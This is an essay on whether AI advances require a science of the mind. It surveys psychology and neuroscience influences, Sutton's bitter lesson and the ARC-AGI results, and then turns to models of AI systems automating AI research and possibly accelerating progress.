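On a measure of citation diversity, a field scores 0 if it cites only one other field and 0.5 if it splits its citations equally between two. Natural language processing's score fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, roughly the score for sending 81% of citations to one field and 19% to another. Among its shrinking share of citations to fields outside computer science, the proportion going to linguistics fell from 60.3% to 26.9% between 2000 and 2020, while psychology's rose. Wahle and colleagues suspect that psychology's rise comes from programs that deal with emotion, behaviour and well-being, which would make psychology useful mainly for applications.

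Jiang and colleagues collected 25,843 papers from seven leading venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,962 that mentioned language models in the title or abstract, 1,006 (about 25%) cited at least one psychology publication. A single citation is weak evidence of influence, since it could refer to a questionnaire that researchers gave to a finished model. But the count leaves out any work that the database classified as both psychology and computer science, which may include some of the most relevant research.

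Falling shares of citations don't necessarily mean that AI has lost anything. Computer science has grown so much that its share would rise even if researchers read as much psychology as before. A reader of the blog suggested that aeroplane designers might likewise have cited less ornithology after the Wright brothers. A single citation can also matter more than hundreds of others. According to The Transmitter, John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the digital computer cites only McCulloch and Pitts.

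There is less evidence on neuroscience, and the available studies mainly cover AI within that field. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) found that AI-related papers have spread less widely across neuroscience since the 1990s than other papers. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that the core disciplines of neuroscience have lost influence over AI research in the field. If Gershman is right that ideas flow mostly from AI to neuroscience, those ideas seem to reach only part of the field.

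### An old debt

The record suggests that AI's founding ideas did draw on the study of minds and brains, and that its recent methods drew on it much less. Even for the founding ideas, cognitive science wasn't strictly necessary, since engineers had at least part of another route to each of the older methods. None of the inventors had the adequate science of the mind that Waltz wanted. They worked from fragments of knowledge, some of them wrong, and LeCun's network benefited from leaving out part of the biology.

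The weaker claim, that studying minds sped up progress, is easier to defend, partly because an interest in the mind gave some researchers a reason to persist with neural networks. The networks performed poorly for much of the time between the perceptron and AlexNet, and an engineer who cared only about results had good reason to work on something else. Rumelhart and Hinton, who had both trained in psychology, also had a reason to continue, because they thought the brain must work in roughly the same way. Kelley and Linnainmaa had the calculation that trains today's networks years earlier, but they used it to study flight paths and rounding errors.

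## Do further advances need a science of the mind?

Waltz's claim about a science of cognition concerned machines as intelligent as people, so he could still be right even though the latest breakthroughs borrowed little from psychology or neuroscience. People who agree with him usually point to things that children and animals do easily and AI systems do badly.

### A video game about an igloo

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with DeepMind's Atari-playing network on the game Frostbite. The player hops between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo and must get inside it before time runs out.

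After 924 hours of play, the network scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer with about two hours of practice. A later version reached 83% of the human score, but after its first two hours it played little better than at random. Two of the researchers watched an expert play on YouTube for two minutes, and both beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice.

Lake and his co-authors think people learn this quickly because they already know so much. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals. Older children and adults build causal models of how things work, make new concepts out of familiar parts, and get better at learning with practice. Someone who understands Frostbite can also switch goals immediately, for instance to get the lowest possible score or to beat a friend by only a few points, whereas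 the network would need retraining.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because the network started from nothing and the people did not. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point. But they allowed that a network might learn some of the missing knowledge from earlier tasks instead of having engineers build it in, and they called AI research that ignores human cognition "perfectly reasonable". Their claim is weaker than Waltz's, because they see the study of people as a promising route to better machines but not the only one.

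AI systems have since learned some of these abilities. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was above the human level, although it still did badly at Frostbite. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could combine made-up words in new ways about as well as people can. It learned to do this by practicing on many small artificial languages. Cognitive science still helped Lake and Baroni choose which ability to test and devise exercises that taught it.

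### An artificial beaver

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 co-authors, including LeCun and Bengio, argue that AI researchers should start by matching the perception and movement that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. They argue that this is most of the work of building general intelligence, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller.

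They propose an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original version, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the new one, an artificial beaver passes if nobody can tell its behaviour, including its dam building, from a real beaver's. Researchers would start with artificial worms and flies and work up to rodents and primates, guided by neuroscientists' existing recordings of these animals' brains and behaviour.

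AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models have become very good at mathematics and programming, while robots have improved much more slowly. Progress in abstract reasoning evidently didn't require animal skills first. Developing those skills may still require neuroscience, but Zador and colleagues concede that the hardest part will be deciding which details of the brain matter. Gershman, who co-wrote the Frostbite paper, has much the same doubt about learning from the brain.

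Their argument about energy is stronger. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, whereas a brain runs on about 20 watts and so uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. However, a developer can train a model once and copy it for millions of users, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The comparison also doesn't show that there is anything a less efficient machine could never learn.

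In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) renewed the call for AI based on neuroscience. They describe the two fields as still only loosely connected, which means AI has progressed rapidly since 2022 without much of the help that Zador's group thought it needed.

### LeCun and Marcus

In several talks in 2025, LeCun argued that machines can't reach human-level intelligence by learning mainly from text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so he estimates that the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through vision alone. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy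 reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in the question, because he left Meta to found a company that works on the alternative.

The byte count probably exaggerates how much a child learns by seeing, because one moment looks much like the next. Hillis had reached a very different estimate in Daedalus from experiments on memorising syllables, which suggested that people store well under 100 bits a second in long-term memory. Even someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day and forgot nothing would know less than 50 billion bits (about 6 × 10^9 bytes) by the age of 20. The two estimates measure different things, since a child can learn to see without remembering each scene. But people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent with far less sensory data than LeCun's calculation assumes.

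Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, argues more directly that AI needs cognitive science. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025, he recommended three ideas from the field: explicit models of the world, some built-in knowledge of things like space, time and causality, and different mechanisms for different kinds of problem. Earlier that summer, he had argued that AI companies were already proving him right, because their language models now write and run programs, which is a form of symbolic AI.

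Language models do solve many problems better with such tools, but engineers didn't need psychology to learn that computers are good at running programs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus disputed that it had reached general intelligence. He may be right about that too, but we can't infer from a shortfall which science will overcome it.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against building in ideas about the mind comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, thinks that general methods which make use of growing compute have always beaten human knowledge in the end. He gives four examples:

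| Field | What researchers built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | human understanding of the game | massive search, in 1997 |
| Go | human knowledge and special features of the game | search, and learning by self-play |
| Speech recognition | knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | statistical methods, then neural networks |
| Vision | hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes | neural networks trained on many images |

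Sutton argues that compute hardly grows during a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to get better results. Over a somewhat longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, but the programs full of human knowledge stop improving, partly because the knowledge makes them too complicated to benefit from the extra compute. He concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

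Sutton chose these examples knowing how they had turned out, and the vision example supports his argument less clearly than the others. He lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. But convolutional networks build in a symmetry by sharing weights, and Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems kept this idea. His explanation also depends on compute getting steadily cheaper. If that slows, human knowledge will stay useful for longer.

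In the essay, Sutton is also less opposed to the study of minds than its reputation suggests. He objects to building in what people know, such as how space or objects work, but he wants researchers to build in methods of learning. His own method grew partly out of experiments on animals. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he called animal learning a source of inspiration but not a constraint. He could therefore find a science of the mind useful if it explained how minds learn rather than cataloguing what they contain.

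### Sutton on language models

Sutton has doubts about large language models, though many people cite his essay as a reason to build ever larger ones. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models use enormous amounts of compute but are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he thinks would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

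Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that it has no goal by which to judge its answers. Patel replied that developers now give models goals, such as solving mathematics problems, and that the models improve with practice. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of a proof step without observing anything. Patel also pointed out that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so children have to imitate their elders. Sutton regarded imitation as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence.

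This view is surprisingly close to that of Zador's group, and it has faced the same difficulty since 2022, because the systems that advanced fastest began by imitating human text. Sutton now also has a stake in the alternative, as a founder of Oak Lab, a company that aims to build machines that keep learning from experience.

### Building what nobody understands

Sutton wants researchers to understand how learning works. In 1988, Hillis concluded from his simulations that even a little understanding might be enough, although he expected the builders of an intelligent machine would need to know some of its principles.

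He said researchers could find those principles by studying brains and minds, developing a theory of what intelligence requires, or experimenting on artificial systems such as neural networks. The last approach needs no science of the mind. Kaplan and his colleagues used it to find that a language model's error falls predictably as the model gets larger.

Hillis also guessed the result rather well. He thought the artificial system would not be intelligent by itself, and that people would have to fill it with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. He warned that it would pick up bad ideas as well as good ones. This is a fair description of training a network on human writing. But his estimate of the storage an intelligent machine would need, about 10^9 bits give or take a factor of 100, was much too low. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up nearly 3 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each.

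Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, observes that language models do many tasks without anyone understanding their internal calculations. He also estimates the chance of matching the brain without a theory of it. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, using at most 10^45 operations by his estimate. AI developers may have used as many as 10^30 so far. If the amount needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 factors of ten between these figures, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15, giving a 20% chance of success.

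Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The only reason to assume that each factor of ten is equally likely is that nobody knows the real odds. But the calculation does show that, to help, a science of the mind would have to speed up a search that developers are already making.

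### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by learning from data. In their abstract on MathPsych, they call any AI systems built in the near future "decoys" at best, and propose using AI to test theories of the mind instead.

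The proof imagines an engineer who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

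Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those acceptable in s. If 5 of 100 possible replies are acceptable, a random choice is right 5% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a margin of ε. The margin can shrink as the size n of the situation's description grows, but not too quickly.

To show that this is hard, van Rooij's group connects it to another problem. Someone receives a stream of examples, each with a yes-or-no answer, and must say which of two things is true: either some short program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program did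 better than a coin toss. That would give her a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which most experts believe does not exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. In the NP-hard problem, the examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, whereas human behaviour is one particular source with a lot of structure. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show that human behaviour is a source from which no fast method can learn. The original argument would also imply that nobody could train a network to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, or even to tell dark images from bright ones.

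Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure, including secret codes whose output no learner could predict. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for such procedures, and that examples which include the written steps may be much easier to learn from, though he doesn't claim to have shown that learning will succeed. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem more modestly than the abstract does. In its version, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

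Every learning method makes assumptions that help it find some patterns more easily than others, and it works well when the data contain those patterns. This is why convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs. Waltz also thought that learning needs a starting point, and he expected a science of the mind to supply it. But engineers can find good starting points too, as they did with weight sharing.

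### Puzzles based on psychology

If AI needed a science of the mind, it would probably get stuck on tests of abilities that psychologists consider basic. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed such a test in 2019. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, so that nobody could succeed just by knowing more facts.

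The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder version in 2025 and an interactive one in 2026. The interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. People can solve every game, although they have to work out both the rules and the goal themselves.

| Test | Early score of the best AI models | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | above 90% (2026) |
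| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | under 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and passes back its moves. According to the Foundation, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Much of the shortfall on the standard harness may therefore have come from lacking a good way to keep track of what had happened.

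Leading developers publish little about their training, so outsiders can't fully explain these gains. The published methods draw little on psychology. Reasoning models try out rules in writing and check them against the examples. Other programs write short code for each puzzle, run it, and revise it until it reproduces the examples. The Nvidia team that won the Foundation's 2025 contest generated large numbers of artificial puzzles for training, then adjusted the network's weights using the examples in each test puzzle. Psychology's main contribution was the test itself, which gave developers a goal.

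In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which did borrow from the brain. It has a slow part and a fast part, modelled on the different speeds at which brain regions work. With only 27 million weights, it solved 40% of the puzzles in a public set from the original test. When the Foundation replaced this design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score barely changed. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then dropped the biological rationale and reached about 45% with a single network a quarter of the size.

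These results count against the claim that machines can't acquire such abilities without a science of the mind. They count less strongly against the view of Lake and colleagues, who expected better systems to bring rich prior knowledge to new problems. A language model does this, but it gets the knowledge from an enormous amount of text.

### What is still different

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on that much language. The model therefore needed roughly 100,000 times as much language as a child. The gap in compute is smaller. Erdil estimates that a brain does about 10^24 operations in 30 years, about 1/500 of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4.

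The brain has a better learning algorithm in this respect. Whether AI needs such an algorithm depends on how much data is available. Developers can collect trillions of words of text and generate endless mathematics problems, but they can't get millions of examples of a rare disease or of one company's unwritten habits. A theory of how children learn from so little data would be most valuable in such cases.

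The other large difference is learning after deployment. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it. The released model can still use whatever is in its current text, including notes from earlier conversations, but a person can change much more deeply. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed described people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet.

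Simply updating the weights after each new example doesn't work, because the changes damage what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some companies avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating the model in large batches, but then a single user can't teach the model something specific. Sutton thinks the problem can be solved. He would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change, and regularly add new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning.

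The study of brains could plausibly help here, since mammals learn throughout their lives without this kind of collapse. But one remedy drawn from it, elastic weight consolidation, did not become standard. Sutton's remedy comes mostly from work on learning algorithms.

### What researchers expect

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 for "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion". They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

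| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (programs that combine several mental abilities) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |

The top three approaches all involve the study of minds or brains, but the field went on to use the next three. The majority therefore predicted poorly, although most respondents answered before it was clear how much AlexNet would change. The sample was also small, at 170 people, and it favoured cognitive science because many of them had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general intelligence, where interest in the mind was unusually strong.

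For its March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, the AAAI asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. They answered before the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and some may have changed their minds since.

The result is also weak evidence about whether AI needs cognitive science, because people can doubt scaling for very different reasons. Sutton, LeCun and Marcus would presumably all agree with the 76%. But Sutton wants algorithms that never stop learning, and LeCun wants networks that predict abstract summaries of the world. Of the three, only Marcus wants to build findings from cognitive science directly into the machine.

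## Can AI systems take the place of a growing human workforce?

If scaling up current approaches isn't enough, someone has to find new ones, and Solomonoff expected machines to do most of that work eventually. In his 1985 essay, he complains that too few people work on general theory, but he also presents a small mathematical model in which the shortage of researchers ends permanently because money can buy machines that do research.

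### Solomonoff's equations

The model starts once a machine can solve problems about as well as a human scientist. From then on, spending on computers adds members to the research community. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending. At the starting prices, an R of 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year. Solomonoff set the constant A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years.

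The second equation can also be written as dx/dt = A c x. According to the first, x equals (dc/dt)/R, so

dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt)

The right side is the rate of change of A c²/(2R). Since x and c both start at 1, it follows that x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the first equation gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice as big grows four times as fast. Growing from 10 to 20 times its original size takes about seven months, and growing from 20 to 40 times takes half that. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, and the community goes from 10 times its original size to infinite size in about 14 months.

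Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times than the ones Solomonoff printed:

| Spending rate R | Years until c is infinite, as printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Spending matters surprisingly little, since cutting it by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long. Most of the growth comes at the end of the wait. With an R of 0.1, the community hasn't quite doubled after five years and is about 12 times its original size after ten. It passes 100 times its original size about six weeks before the end.

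Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the human community, would then cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from that point gives an R of 0.1, and the equations reach infinity in about 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The date also assumes that somebody has already built a machine that can do a scientist's work.

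The result depends on the second equation, in which progress is proportional to the number of researchers, no matter how advanced the computers already are. In the idea production function, this means λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

A weaker assumption would be enough, though. If the second equation becomes d(ln x)/dt = A c^λ x^(−β), the same steps show that c still becomes infinite in finite time as long as λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, growth keeps slowing down. Chips have a β of only about 0.2. With that value and an R of 0.1, c becomes infinite after 14.6 years instead of 11. With the β of 2.4 used earlier for the US economy, it never does. So Solomonoff's conclusion still holds with the diminishing returns that economists have measured in chips, the technology he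 had in mind. But it leaves out the time it takes to build chip factories and test new designs.

### Software that speeds up its own improvement

Software can be improved without building factories. In 2025, Forethought modeled whether progress would keep speeding up without any new computers if AI systems did all the research on AI software. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI systems doing research, which improve the software further.

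Suppose the available computers can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes eight months.

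Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 32-fold in 300 days. If r is 3, each takes 37% less time than the last, and all the doublings would finish within 81 days unless physical limits stopped them first.

Forethought's estimate of r starts from measurements such as the 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought then raises it by as much as a factor of two for improvements made after the main training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgments, not measurements, and without them the range would be much closer to 1.

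The most serious objection is that researchers made all this progress while their compute was growing rapidly. Larger computers allowed more experiments, and each increase in scale may have opened up new ideas that were easy to find. Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, which leaves it unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down. Gundlach and colleagues strengthen the objection with their finding that most of the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale.

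Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whether this is enough depends on how well research labour can replace experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* found two opposite answers to that question.

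Training time is another obstacle, because a new model may take months to train. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For instance, a 30-fold gain could let the next run finish in a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain to improve the model.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If building each generation of AI takes at least a month, there can be only 12 generations in a year. Even if each were ten times as capable as the last, the total gain would be a trillionfold. This rules out infinite growth, as Solomonoff already did, but not very fast growth. The paper also points out that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in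 intelligence.

### Many weak researchers or one good one?

Solomonoff and Forethought treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI rejects this because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

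His model divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each unit of compute gets done. The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them holds back the whole. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L is the number of people, then even unlimited compute can't raise research output above

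L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks can raise output at most sixfold, and automating 90% can raise it at most nearly 370-fold. If the tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), the limits are twofold and tenfold.

Raising capability without efficiency also fails, because AI can then attempt more tasks but the same number of AI researchers has to cover all of them. Progress therefore keeps speeding up only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, which requires the returns to research to exceed 1 for each.

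Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. For capability, he estimates returns of 3.45 from METR's time horizons. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do.

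Both returns are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 9% to more than threefold, and learning the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

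The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so it can't address the main objection to Forethought's model. It also treats AI with better judgment than the best human researchers only as an efficiency gain. These two limitations bias its results in opposite directions.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach and ask how much today's AI systems help to build better ones. They multiply three quantities, and progress can speed up on its own only if the product is above 1:

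returns to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the last quantity at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

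Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it is rising. At 9% a point, the seven extra points make research about 1.9 times as productive. That eventually yields algorithms 1.9 times as efficient, which produce a further gain of a little under 1.5 times, and so on, with each round adding less than the one before. In this calculation, AI speeds up AI research, but not enough to sustain the acceleration without more people or compute.

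The conclusion depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold would double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they think AI already provides. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown faster than threefold as a result, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

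The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in productivity, while Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about fourfold in a document on Claude Mythos Preview. People are bad at estimating this effect. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people's estimates have.

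Even a real acceleration might not last if AI helps with only some kinds of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI systems find a way to make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost then falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process can save almost nothing more. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to research instead of processors. AI may help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and least with choosing a new network design.

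### What developers report about their own research

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the companies that sell these systems, and outsiders can't check it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged whether its system met this definition.

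By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the count.

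If an agent's day of work were worth a person's, OpenAI's research workforce would have become about four times as large, and Solomonoff's equations would make progress about four times as fast. OpenAI doesn't claim a speedup close to that. Its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Its supply of compute also grew, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

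OpenAI's figures on success are more informative than those on usage. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of task difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded, and the results exclude uncertain cases.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, though no model can yet design and build its successor alone. Each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

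Anthropic tried a better method in its later index, which, according to Tadepalli, divides the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic says that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. The company used its own models to produce the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual scores.

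This is much slower automation than Tadepalli's calculation from time horizons implies. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work, the share left to people should fall by about 70% in six months, but the share that Claude didn't lead fell by about a quarter. The two measures differ, since people may still lead work that a model could do. But the gap suggests time horizons, which are measured on self-contained tasks, may overstate how quickly AI takes over real research. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress.

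### What forecasters expected

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The two organizations measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew as much in any two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

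| What forecasters had to suppose | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Surprisingly, learning that AI could outperform people at a month of open-ended research (the second row) barely changed the experts' median. They may already have expected AI to reach that level, or thought that compute would limit progress anyway. But they thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

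The survey had so few participants that one person changing their mind can move a median considerably, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. It also took place before most of the developments of 2026. Progress has sped up on at least one measure since the period the forecasters used for comparison. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. That is about one and a half times as fast, well short of three times, and growth in compute accounts for part of the speedup.

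### If machines count as researchers

The size of an AI research workforce is better measured by the human research time it could replace than by the number of copies running. Forethought expects that the compute used to train a leading model will soon be enough to run millions of copies of it. But if a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. The copies may also repeat each other's work, and Trammell's limit on how far research can be divided would apply to them as much as to people.

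With that measure, the claim that progress needs a growing workforce can stay true while the number of people stays the same. Suppose AI systems do all the research. The size of the workforce is then the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. The earlier formula for steady progress, g_A = r g_S, becomes

g_A = r (g_C + g_A)

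where g_C is the growth rate of compute. If r is below 1, this gives g_A = r g_C / (1 − r). With an r of 0.5, software improves exactly as fast as compute grows. With the 0.83 estimated for chess, it improves nearly five times as fast.

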